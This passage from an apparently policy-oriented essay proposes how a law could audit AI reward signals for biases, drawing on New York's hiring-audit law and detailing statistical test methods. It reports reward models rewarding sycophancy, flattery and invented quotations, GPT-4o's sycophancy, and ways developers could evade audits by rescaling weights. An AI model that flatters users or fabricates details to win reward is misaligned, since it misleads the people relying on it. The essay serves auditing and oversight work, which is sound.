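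Lawyers could also dispute whether this method uses a reward model. The weights came from rankings, so the formula is arguably a reward model trained on preferences. But Gaebler and colleagues note that one could also set the weights directly. A developer that set them by hand to the same 89 numbers would get identical rewards, but the formula would no longer fit the usual definition of a reward model. Like the employer that leases the same résumé scorer, the developer would escape the audit.

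### Three definitions

A law could define the covered signals by technique, by function or by their share of training. A definition by technique would cover any model trained on preference judgments to give answers a numerical score. A definition by function would cover any signal that ranks answers on more than correctness. A definition by share might, for example, cover any signal used in at least a quarter of the training steps.

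| Signal | By technique | By function | By share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | Covered | Covered | Escapes if used in few steps |
| AI grader with a rubric | Escapes | Covered | Escapes if used in few steps |
| User ratings | Covered only if a reward model learns from them | Covered | Escapes if used in few steps |
| Direct preference optimization | Escapes | Covered if "signal" includes preference data | Escapes if used in few steps |
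| Automatic check against a known answer | Escapes | Exempt | Covered if used in many steps |

The technique definition is the easiest to write and apply, and a court would understand it. But it would not have covered Kimi K2's rubrics, and it would give developers a reason to switch to AI graders even if those were no better. Any law that names a technique in this field is likely to be out of date within a few years.

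A share threshold would spare developers from auditing trivial signals, but it could also exempt small signals that matter a great deal. In DeepSeek's second round of reinforcement learning, the preference-based rewards applied in about 24% of the steps, just under the threshold, while the checks of mathematics and code would have been well over it. The auditor would therefore have examined the signals least likely to favor flattery. OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward, one signal among many, also shows how far a small signal's effects can spread.

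Measuring the share by weight would be worse. When a developer adds several signals together, each one contributes its weight times its score, and

$$w \cdot r = \frac{w}{10} \cdot (10r)$$

A developer could multiply a reward model's scores by ten, reduce its weight from 0.4 to 0.04, and train exactly the same model. A weight test for reward models would therefore be easier to avoid than New York's, which an employer can avoid only by changing how it makes decisions.

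The functional definition seems clearly the best of the three, but its exemption for judging correctness needs a clearer boundary. A developer could claim the exemption by instructing an AI grader to judge only whether an answer about history is correct. Such a grader can still respond to tone, much as the open reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored correct answers lower for sounding unsure.

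Exempting all automatically calculated rewards wouldn't work either. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, to stop it from mixing languages. A simple program can calculate that proportion, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A similar reward in a model for bilingual users might penalize the model for writing the way they do.

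A workable exemption would therefore have two conditions. A fixed program containing no learned model must produce the signal, and the result must depend only on whether the answer passes a test or matches a reference. Unit tests for code would usually qualify, as would a check of the final number in a mathematics problem. An AI grader would not qualify, whatever its instructions. Some harmless graders would then need an audit, which is a real drawback, but developers would have much less room to argue that their graders are exempt.

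The law also has to cover scores that a developer uses to choose training examples. Gaebler and colleagues used such scores to change their models' political leanings, and a definition limited to reinforcement learning would not have covered this.

Developers could fairly object that this scope is too broad. A frontier training run may use a very large number of graders and rubrics, and testing each one for every attribute would be slow and expensive. The law could reduce the burden by treating a weighted sum as one signal, so a rubric with 89 items would need one set of tests instead of 89. It could also let the auditor test a sample of the narrower signals, as long as the auditor, not the developer, picks the sample.

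### Which developers, and who decides

The definition of a covered developer should depend on facts that outsiders can check. State laws on frontier AI already use size thresholds, and a reward-signal law could adopt one of them. "Developers whose reward signals substantially shape model behavior" would be a poor test because only the developer could apply it.

Once a developer is over the threshold, it should have to file a list of every signal used to train each released model, including any it considers exempt and why. This would deal with most of the null compliance problem. In New York, researchers found no audit for 373 of the 391 employers, and the law didn't require any of them to explain why. If each had been required to state that it used no such tool, or that it used one but gave the interview more weight, the city could have checked a sample of the statements. A developer could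 still lie, but a regulator can investigate and punish a false statement, whereas silence under Local Law 144 didn't show whether an employer had broken the law. Developers could file the list confidentially, since their choice of signals is commercially valuable.

Some developers will get their reward models or graders from another company. If the duty covered only signals the developer built itself, developers could easily avoid it by outsourcing, and the auditor would again be dealing with a company that doesn't have what the auditor needs to test. The developer should stay responsible for any signal it trains on, and its contract with the supplier should guarantee the auditor's access.

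Companies that further train an open model are a harder case. Their training signals can change the model's behavior, but most of these companies are small. A size threshold would exempt the small ones, which is probably acceptable for a first law as long as a large company can't avoid the duty by starting from someone else's model.

### When a change needs a new audit

New York requires audits yearly, and the provision that sets this schedule doesn't mention model updates. If a vendor retrains its model the day after an audit, the employer may rely on numbers from the old version for almost a year.

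That would be a bad fit for AI development, where a model can get several major updates a year, as GPT-4o did. A full audit for every change would be just as impractical, since developers adjust their training signals constantly and many experiments never reach the public. It makes more sense for the developer to compare its signals with those behind the last fully audited version before releasing each new one.

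A new signal should always require a full audit, and so should a new base model, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from their base models. For new weights, edited rubrics or fresh preference data, rerunning the auditor's existing tests might be enough. These changes can't be exempt, given what Gaebler and colleagues achieved with weights alone, but scoring an existing set of answers again takes much less work than designing a new audit.

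If the rerun shows that an attribute effect has changed by more than a set amount, a full audit would follow. The law should use the last full audit as the baseline, because comparing each release only with the previous one would miss small changes that add up. Suppose the limit is two percentage points in the predicted chance that a flattering answer beats a plain one. Five releases could each add exactly two points without triggering an audit, raising that chance from a neutral 50% to 60%.

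## Choosing which attributes to test

New York's hiring audits have to cover race and sex, but not age or disability. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the public summary of a July 2025 audit, lists nine characteristics that the auditor did not examine, including age, disability, religion, pregnancy and sexual orientation.

The city's rule sets only a minimum, so auditors could also have tested attributes it doesn't require, such as disability, pregnancy and age. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that nearly all reported results only for the required groups. The paper also cites research that traces the absence of those three attributes from the law to industry lobbying.

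An audit can leave out groups even within the listed categories. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate and give a reason for the omission. Gerchick and colleagues found that this exclusion often left Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives without a ratio.

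The pymetrics audit lists "N/A" instead of a ratio for three groups: 378 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander candidates, 398 American Indian or Alaska Native candidates, and 2,440 candidates of two or more races. There was no good statistical reason to leave out a group of 2,440. Its selection rate was 52.7%, against 59.0% for Black candidates, the most-selected group, and with this many people a gap that size is very unlikely to be chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, and pymetrics classes ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 as evidence of bias that employers should monitor. It classes ratios of 0.9 and above as "no evidence of bias", and every race ratio it published is in that range.

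A percentage is the wrong test here because the reliability of a selection rate depends on the number of people in the group, not its share of the total. The city's "culture fit" example has 168 applicants, so a group of four men exceeds the 2% threshold and is given a ratio. Very small groups do cause problems, though. The highest selection rate in the pymetrics audit was 64.5%, for 138 American Indian or Alaska Native women. If they had been the benchmark, the ratio for men of two or more races would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold.

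*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024), written by staff of the auditing firm Eticas.ai, recommends abolishing the 2% rule. It cites census figures showing that women of two or more races make up less than 2% of New Yorkers, as do men of two or more races. An auditor whose data mirrored the city could therefore omit both groups, which together number about 235,000 people, from the combined comparison. A minimum head count, with a margin of error beside each ratio, would probably work better than abolishing the rule.

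Reward model audits can largely avoid this problem because the auditor writes the test answers and can produce as many about Native Hawaiians as about white people, while a hiring auditor is limited to whoever applied. A law on reward models therefore doesn't need a 2% rule. The bigger danger is that the list of attributes leaves one out.

A short list could do harm, since developers will fix what is on it and suppressing one preference can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small Llama model against a leading open reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice results held steady. Training without the penalty neither raised the model's expressed confidence nor lowered its accuracy on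 the open-ended questions.

The same researchers reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training and found none with enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect. They recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy together, in answers that the altered reward has shaped. A statutory list should at least require testing those three together.

### Four kinds of attribute

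Suppose a reward model favors medical answers that tell the reader to see a doctor. That preference is sensible for chest pain but a nuisance for a paper cut. Every setting has drawbacks. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the reward for fulfilling requests, their trained models became more helpful but also more harmful. Whether an attribute effect is a fault depends on the developer's aim and whether that aim is acceptable, which is easier to judge for some attributes than for others.

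Attributes of the person concerned include gender, race, religion and dialect. A difference in reward is normally a fault if only a name or pronoun has changed, as in two reference letters describing the same work. The difference can be intended when the attribute affects what the answer should be. Advice on cancer screening should differ between men and women, and advice on taking insulin during Ramadan should allow for fasting. Dialect is less clear, because a developer might reasonably want answers in standard English or in the user's dialect. Either way, the reward model should give the higher reward to the better of two answers in the same dialect.

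Sycophancy means favoring responses that agree with the user's stated view, and rewarding it is a fault whenever the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Gaebler and colleagues had models rate the same poem or mathematical solution twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The two ratings should match. An auditor needs a comparison like this because a response may agree with the user simply because the user is right. On matters of taste, the response should reflect the user's preferences, so a user who hates cilantro should get a recipe without it.

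Political and moral slant is the most contentious kind of attribute to test because people disagree about what counts as neutral. Many would accept that a reward model should give equal scores to equally good arguments for and against a higher minimum wage. The losing side in an election may call it slant when the model scores a true account of who won above a false one, but few people would want the two scored equally. Safety training is also meant to create some moral slant, such as a lower reward for helping with fraud.

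Style covers length, confidence and formatting, and how much of each is appropriate often depends on the request. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, strongly favored lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. A developer would probably want that. The model also favored bold type across the broad mix, which is harder to defend. Fein and colleagues found two effects that a drafter could easily overlook: a preference for the style of particular language models and a sensitivity to the order of answers.

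### Searching without a list

An auditor can also look for preferences that nobody has named. Wang and colleagues automated the search with language models:

1. Several models answer each prompt, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers did not mention that they were looking for biases, so that the model would not simply list well-known ones.
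3. Another model rewrites answers to make matched pairs with and without each attribute, and the reward model scores both versions.
4. A separate AI judge compares the two versions. An attribute counts as a bias only if the reward model favors it and the judge does not.
5. The program drops weak proposals, generates variations on the promising ones and repeats the tests. The survivors face new prompts, with rewrites by models from three different companies.

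The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates in seven of them. Ten of the 17 replicated on a final set of unseen prompts.

The oddest candidate was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about the assistant's political opinions. A single typo in the sampled answers led to a proposal about spelling mistakes. The reward model scored spelling mistakes lower, and repeated words lower still, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward. A legislature would be very unlikely to include extra spacing in a list of attributes to test.

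More seriously, the search found that the reward model preferred quotations attributed to officials when users asked about events that had never happened. In a broader follow-up test, invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance that a judge would choose the invented version, but the AI judge chose it about 16% of the time.

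In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model specifically to propose attributes. Given two answers, the model suggests which feature earned one of them the higher reward. If the suggestion is right, adding that feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. The researchers used the proposals that passed both tests, along with some that didn't, to train the model to make better ones.

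Across three open reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained model's proposals passed both tests, compared with 19% to 23% for a method that picks attributes from a predefined list. Without that training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed, so more than half of the advantage seems to come from dropping the list. Even the best version's proposals mostly failed, so an auditor should never publish a language model's explanation of a reward without testing it.

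From just 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspect preferences in one reward model: padding, prestigious wording, repeating the user's details back, straying into related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two are close to opposites, so an auditor with "confidence" on a fixed list might average them and miss both preferences.

The researchers then retrained that reward model on examples in which the worse answer had one of the suspect features. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so targeting the suspect features accounts for only a modest part of the gain.

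Adversarial failure discovery doesn't use attributes. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) started with a language model that writes good answers. At each step, they chose one of its most probable next tokens that lowered the reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer that the reward model scores badly. To find bad answers with high scores, they reversed the process, using a model trained on flipped preferences. The method was better than random changes and a list-based search at finding underrated good answers, and about as good as both at finding overrated bad ones.

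Adding about 4,250 of these failures to 42,537 existing comparisons made a new reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, so an auditor would still need to work out what the wrongly scored answers had in common.

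If a law also covers AI graders, auditors need similar tools for them. *BiasScope* applies a cycle of discovery and validation to language models that act as judges.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and checked the results by hand. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional, which many people would call good advice. A mandatory audit also couldn't rely on one developer's product to judge a rival's.

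Findings from open-ended searches also vary from one search to the next, so they are a poor basis for penalties or for comparing companies. The best arrangement is probably a short fixed list of attributes that every auditor tests, plus an open-ended search whose confirmed findings the auditor must report. Findings that recur across developers could then be added to the list.

### Reward models with visible attributes

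Some reward models make part of this search unnecessary. An auditor can read the weight on each item in the rubric that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Anthropic's constitution. One item is sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The weight fitted to each model's rankings was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded sycophancy, even though it had used the constitution as its guide when ranking the answers.

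The reward model rated work the user liked above work the user disliked. This bias was visible in the model's weights, and the researchers could correct it directly, whereas with an ordinary reward model someone would have had to think of testing for it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap in ratings, including for types of text that were not in the training data.

Named attributes can also keep some biases out of trained models. In another experiment, the researchers altered the preference data to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias. Models trained with the rubric changed little, because the rubric had an item for whether people were treated differently by gender but no item for which gender benefited.

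Still, the auditor can't just read the weights. Changing one attribute of an answer usually changes its score on several items, so the attribute effect is

$$\Delta R = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta s_k$$

where $\Delta s_k$ is the change in the score on item $k$. Suppose sycophancy has a weight of zero and warmth has a weight of 0.3. If a compliment raises the warmth score by one point and changes nothing else, it raises the reward by 0.3, and the sycophancy weight gives no hint of this. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that any behavior missing from the rubric is outside direct control.

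A developer can approximate an ordinary reward model with a written rubric. OpenAI has described a method called ARGO, in which a model writes candidate rubrics, an AI judge applies them, and training favors the rubrics whose verdicts agree most often with the reward model's. An auditor could use such a rubric to decide what to test. The rubric would be weak evidence that the reward model has no serious flaws, because those flaws may lie in the cases where the two disagree.

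A law shouldn't require visible attributes, but it could reasonably allow a lighter search where a developer uses them.

### Who decides what counts as a fault

A legislature could write the whole list of attributes itself and specify the direction each effect should take. For race and sex it could draw on anti-discrimination law, though governments disagree even there. Regulators might differ, for example, on whether Skywork-8B's mild preference for anti-stereotypical sentences about race is a useful correction or ideology.

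The federal government has already taken a side. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A later president could also require neutrality but define it in the opposite way. If every frontier developer had to pass a political test to operate, whoever controlled the test would have considerable influence over what the public hears from AI.

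The order governs purchasing, where the government has more freedom than it does as a regulator, so a general mandate would face a harder First Amendment test. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and wrote that the government may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A developer would argue that rewarding some answers over others is the same kind of editorial choice. The comparison is plausible but unsettled, because the Court was discussing posts written by people, and a reward model may contain preferences that no one at the company chose.

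A law that only required measurement and publication would not forbid any viewpoint, but it could still compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. Reporting how much the reward changes when an answer gets longer seems to meet that standard, but reporting that a reward model is "left-leaning" may not, because the label is disputed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

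Auditors could instead test each developer against its own published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Officials would then not have to decide which political views are right. This would have been enough to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy, since the Model Spec already discouraged it. But because developers would write the standard they are tested against, they could promise little, or write so vaguely that no result would contradict it.

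As a middle course, the law could name the attributes and the developer could declare in advance which effects it intends. The auditor would report where the measurements differ from the declaration. A developer that wants to reward caution in medical answers could say so and have no discrepancy to explain. If it said nothing about a listed attribute, the law would treat the intended effect as zero, so the developer would gain little by being vague. A declaration would not excuse an effect that existing law forbids.

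Specifications are detailed enough to determine at least whether an attribute should raise or lower the reward. In one version of their reward, Gaebler and colleagues required every desirable behavior to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable one to have a weight of zero or less. An auditor could check the direction of measured effects in the same way. The size of those effects is harder to check, because even a detailed specification rarely settles how much honesty should count against kindness. Two auditors might also turn the same specification into different tests, so the law should require them to publish how they did it.

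The researchers exempted two items, liberal and conservative argument, from their rule about direction. A drafter in the United States should probably treat politics separately too. Requiring every developer to declare a political position would invite the objection that succeeded in *X Corp.*, and treating silence as a promise of neutrality would have a similar problem. It would be safer to test for political slant only where a developer has publicly claimed to be even-handed, since the auditor would be checking a claim the company chose to make.

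However, a developer could avoid the political test by making no such claim. Customers who care could still demand one in their contracts. The 2025 order already takes a similar approach by letting vendors disclose specifications and evaluations to show that they are open about ideological judgments.

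## Measuring how an attribute changes the reward

Rewards for answers to different prompts have no common scale. If a law required every auditor to test whether a reward model treats men and women equally in reference letters, copying Local Law 144's method for tools that give scores would therefore produce a nearly useless result. Under that method, the auditor would compare the shares of letters about women and about men that score above the overall median, which is easy to calculate.

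### Why a common median misleads

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that a reward model could therefore add 4 points to every answer to one prompt without changing its predictions. As a result, training allows this offset to take almost any value for each prompt.

The offsets make no difference to reinforcement learning either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the best model a developer could get by maximizing reward with a penalty for drift:

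$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for prompt $x$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels. Two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt would therefore lead to the same trained model, so an audit should give both the same result.

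Comparing how many of each group's scores are above a common median can show a large gender difference even when gender has no effect on the reward. In an invented example, a reward model scores 100 letters for engineering jobs at about 5 and 100 letters for nursing jobs at about 1, and changing the pronoun doesn't change the score. Of the 100 letters about men, 70 are for engineering jobs, compared with 30 of the 100 about women. So 70% of the letters about men and 30% of those about women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43 (30% divided by 70%).

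Matching the letters would remove this imbalance, but the median could then hide a real effect. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and rewards rise by 1 point from each prompt to the next. Each prompt has a letter about a man and an otherwise identical letter about a woman, which scores 0.2 points lower. Exactly 50 letters of each kind are still above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0.

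However, the offsets can carry some information about quality, even though training doesn't require it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models to pick the top-scoring 30% of responses to 378 prompts. It then subtracted from each score the average reward for other responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. This changed between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selected set's average human-rated helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

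This matters when a developer filters training data with a single cut-off for all prompts. If a reward model gives low scores to every answer in conversations in African American Language, the filter will drop more of those conversations, and comparing answers to the same prompt won't reveal it. For such a filter, something like New York's calculation does make sense. The auditor should write the same conversations in two dialects and compare the shares that pass the developer's actual cut-off.

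### The procedure

For the more common case, where answers to the same prompt compete, the auditor should take seven steps:

1. Sample prompts at random from those the developer used with this reward signal.
2. For each prompt, build a matched pair of answers, one with the attribute and one without.
3. Score both answers in the same way as the developer did during training.
4. Subtract one reward from the other and average the differences over all pairs.
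5. Divide the average by the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt.
6. Calculate a confidence interval.
7. Repeat the calculation for each category of prompt, such as medical advice or coding.

Auditors have to use real prompts rather than invent them, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change the results. In one of the tests by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored pairs of short accounts, one morally acceptable and one not. It scored the acceptable account higher in 39% of pairs with the researchers' standard prompt and in 99.6% with a prompt that included an instruction.

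Dividing by the spread (the standard deviation) is necessary because each reward model has its own scale. For each occupation in *WinoGender*, the pronoun test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez calculated the gap in reward between the female and male versions. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 0.002 points for ArmoRM-8B and about 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B. That doesn't make Eurus thousands of times more biased, since its rewards have no fixed limits. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains, multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. The spread therefore grows in proportion to the constant, so dividing by the spread cancels the scale.

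The same work defines the variance separately for each prompt and each model in training, using the answers that model is likely to write. An auditor can estimate it by having the model write perhaps ten answers to each prompt and measuring how much their rewards vary.

The following figures are invented. An auditor tests flattery with 400 matched pairs, one per prompt. The flattering answer scores 0.15 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, and the 95% interval are

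$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.045 \qquad\qquad 0.15 \pm 1.96 \times 0.045 = 0.06 \text{ to } 0.24$$

If rewards for answers to the same prompt typically vary by 1.2 points, the standardized effect of flattery is 0.15 / 1.2 = 0.125, or about an eighth of the usual spread, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20.

Statisticians often divide by the standard deviation of the differences instead, which would give 0.17 here, but that is a poor choice for this purpose. If a stray comma lowered the reward by almost exactly 0.01 points in every pair, the result would be enormous, even though 0.01 points would almost never change which answer wins.

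The interval also assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If the auditor had used 40 prompts and written ten pairs for each, the ten differences for a prompt might be almost identical. In the worst case, the auditor would in effect have only 40 observations, and the interval would run from −0.13 to 0.43, which includes zero. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did.

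An attribute may still affect the reward even if the interval around its estimated effect includes zero. Young and Matthews (2026) handled this well in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which audited language models' assessments of patients who differed only in race and sex. They could rule out differences in pain ratings of one point or more on a ten-point scale. In the first of their two studies, they also detected no difference in opioid prescriptions, but could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. A law should require auditors to state in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, and let them report "no meaningful effect" only if the whole interval is within that margin.

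A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, but a language model used as a grader may score it differently when run again. An auditor can measure this variation by having the grader score each answer several times. Young and Matthews recommend reporting this "noise floor" beside the results.

### Testing many attributes

An auditor who tests 200 attributes at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 10 false alarms (200 × 0.05) even if none affects the reward. Splitting each test into ten categories makes 2,000 tests and about 100 false alarms. A developer could fairly complain about having to explain them, and a hostile auditor could pick out the most embarrassing ones.

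The remedies use p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the attribute had no effect. Holm's method, which *Rejected Dialects* used for its 17 reward models, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 200 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/200, or 0.00025, the next below 0.05/199, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit to at most 5%.

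The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.00025, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This keeps false alarms to about 5% of the reported findings on average.

The invented flattery result has a p-value of about 0.0009, which would look convincing if flattery were the only attribute tested. As the strongest of 200 results, it would fail both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg. If three other attributes had smaller p-values, it would still fail Holm but would pass Benjamini–Hochberg, whose limit for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.001. With 500 pairs instead of 400, the same average and standard deviation would pass both tests, so the correction needn't make audits much more expensive.

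In the larger of their two studies, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which about 69 would look significant by chance if race and sex had no effect. After they corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate across the whole set, none of the comparisons remained significant.

The law should probably require Holm's method for the short fixed list of attributes, where a finding could have legal consequences and there are few tests to correct for. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an open-ended search, as long as the auditor confirms each finding on new prompts before reporting it.

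### When a rewrite changes too much

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix faulty pairs. Auditors will usually create the pairs by having a language model rewrite real answers, and the model often changes more than they asked it to.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with movie reviews. They tested whether starting a review with a vowel changed its score from a reward model, which it should not. They first added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to change only how each review started, but it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after the rewrite. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

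Their method, also called RATE, rewrites the text twice. GPT-4o rewrites the new version so that it starts with a vowel again, and the auditor compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. In this case, both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

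The method also matters for real reward models. When Reber and colleagues compared the average rewards of longer and shorter answers, they found much larger length effects than with double rewrites. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from the comparison rather than the reward model. An audit law that allowed comparisons of averages could therefore penalize developers for a length bias their reward models barely have.

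Double rewriting is cheap. The researchers spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice. At that rate, 400 pairs for each of 200 attributes would cost about $190, though chatbot answers are often longer than movie reviews.

The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are about the same in both directions, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the attribute. Dialect rewrites can violate the first assumption. Speakers' ratings in *Rejected Dialects* suggest that respelling a text in African American Language can make it awkward, but converting it back to mainstream English would remove much of the awkwardness. Only one of the two rewrites would then be awkward, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the penalty for awkward writing to the dialect. Pairs written by speakers of the dialect are less likely to have this problem.

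Control rewrites are a useful check on either method. The auditor asks the rewriter to rephrase an answer without changing the attribute and measures how much the reward changes. If rephrasing alone adds 0.3 points, a measured flattery effect of 0.3 points from single rewrites is not evidence that flattery raises the reward.

The auditor can also compare rewrites that change an attribute in opposite directions. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses both lengthening and shortening rewrites to train software to recognize how a reward model represents length internally, with a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share. An auditor could do something similar with arithmetic. Suppose lengthening an answer raises its reward by 0.5 and shortening it raises the reward by 0.1. If length has equal and opposite effects in the two directions, rewriting itself adds 0.3, while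 the added length adds 0.2 and the lost length subtracts 0.2.

Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can change the reward by a substantially different amount than removing it from answers that have it. The auditor should report both figures, since their average may not accurately describe either effect.

For some attributes, a perfect pair doesn't exist. A longer answer usually contains more, and a rewriter that shortens it may cut something useful. For their mathematics test, Fein and colleagues therefore allowed the reward model to respond to length, as long as length alone did not make it score a wrong answer above a correct one. This standard works where answers are clearly right or wrong, but it is much harder to apply to an essay or personal advice.

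### Opposite effects in one average

A clean set of pairs can still produce a misleading average. Skywork-8B looked neutral on stereotypes because its preferences on race and gender canceled out, and the same can happen within a single attribute. Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version of *WinoGender* sentences only about 1.2 points lower than the male version on average, and the interval easily included zero. The typical gap for an individual occupation, however, was 27 points in either direction. Some of that is probably noise, since there were only two sentence pairs per occupation, but an auditor who saw only the average would have no reason to investigate the gaps.

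Reporting results by category is the main remedy, but it requires more data. If the 400 flattery pairs were spread evenly over ten categories, each category would have only 40 pairs and a standard error of about 0.14 instead of 0.045. An auditor who wants the original precision in every category needs 400 pairs in each.

The law should fix the categories before the audit starts. Otherwise an auditor could keep dividing the data until an alarming result appeared, or one friendly to the developer could merge categories until it disappeared. The auditor should also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction, next to the same figure for control rewrites. If the attribute produces much larger gaps than ordinary rephrasing, it affects the reward in some cases, even if the overall average is zero.

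### Several signals for one group

With an attribute such as race, the auditor also has to choose how the text will indicate it. The user might have a name that is more common among Black Americans, write in African American Language, or state their race directly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these cues are interchangeable. The study gave three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice, and used names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit statements to indicate who was asking.

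Which group got the better result often depended on the cue. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race produced clearly opposite results, and the same was true of gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have reported a direction that conflicted with most of the other cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

The models also responded to features of the cue that have little to do with race. When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo2-7B never identified a writer of African American Language as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers, so it must have been reacting to the wording. A legislator should therefore list dialect as a separate attribute, because a dialect test is a poor substitute for a test of race.

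These results come from trained models giving advice, so the exact figures may not hold for reward models. But developers build reward models from the same kind of language model, so the problem probably affects them too. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people actually use, and reporting each result along with the range. It also helps to use several names per group, as Young and Matthews advise, because a single name may have odd associations. Other kinds of cue are still needed, because Tonneau and colleagues got nearly identical results from three separate lists of names, but often got different results from names and dialect.

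The format of the test can matter as much as the cue. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 language models requests for financial help from people with names typical of different groups. The models favored ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but disadvantaged some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, the racial gap was $36. It rose to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

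A reward model that scores one answer at a time is never shown both versions in a matched pair together, so this is mainly a problem for AI graders that compare answers directly. The auditor should use the format the developer used in training. For a grader that compares answers, some tests should compare each version separately with other answers, so that the grader is not shown two texts that differ only in a name.

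### A minimum reporting standard

New York tells auditors which ratios to calculate, and a law on reward models should be just as specific about what goes into the report. The table continues the invented flattery audit, with flattery now one of 12 attributes on a fixed list.

| Item | What the auditor must report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
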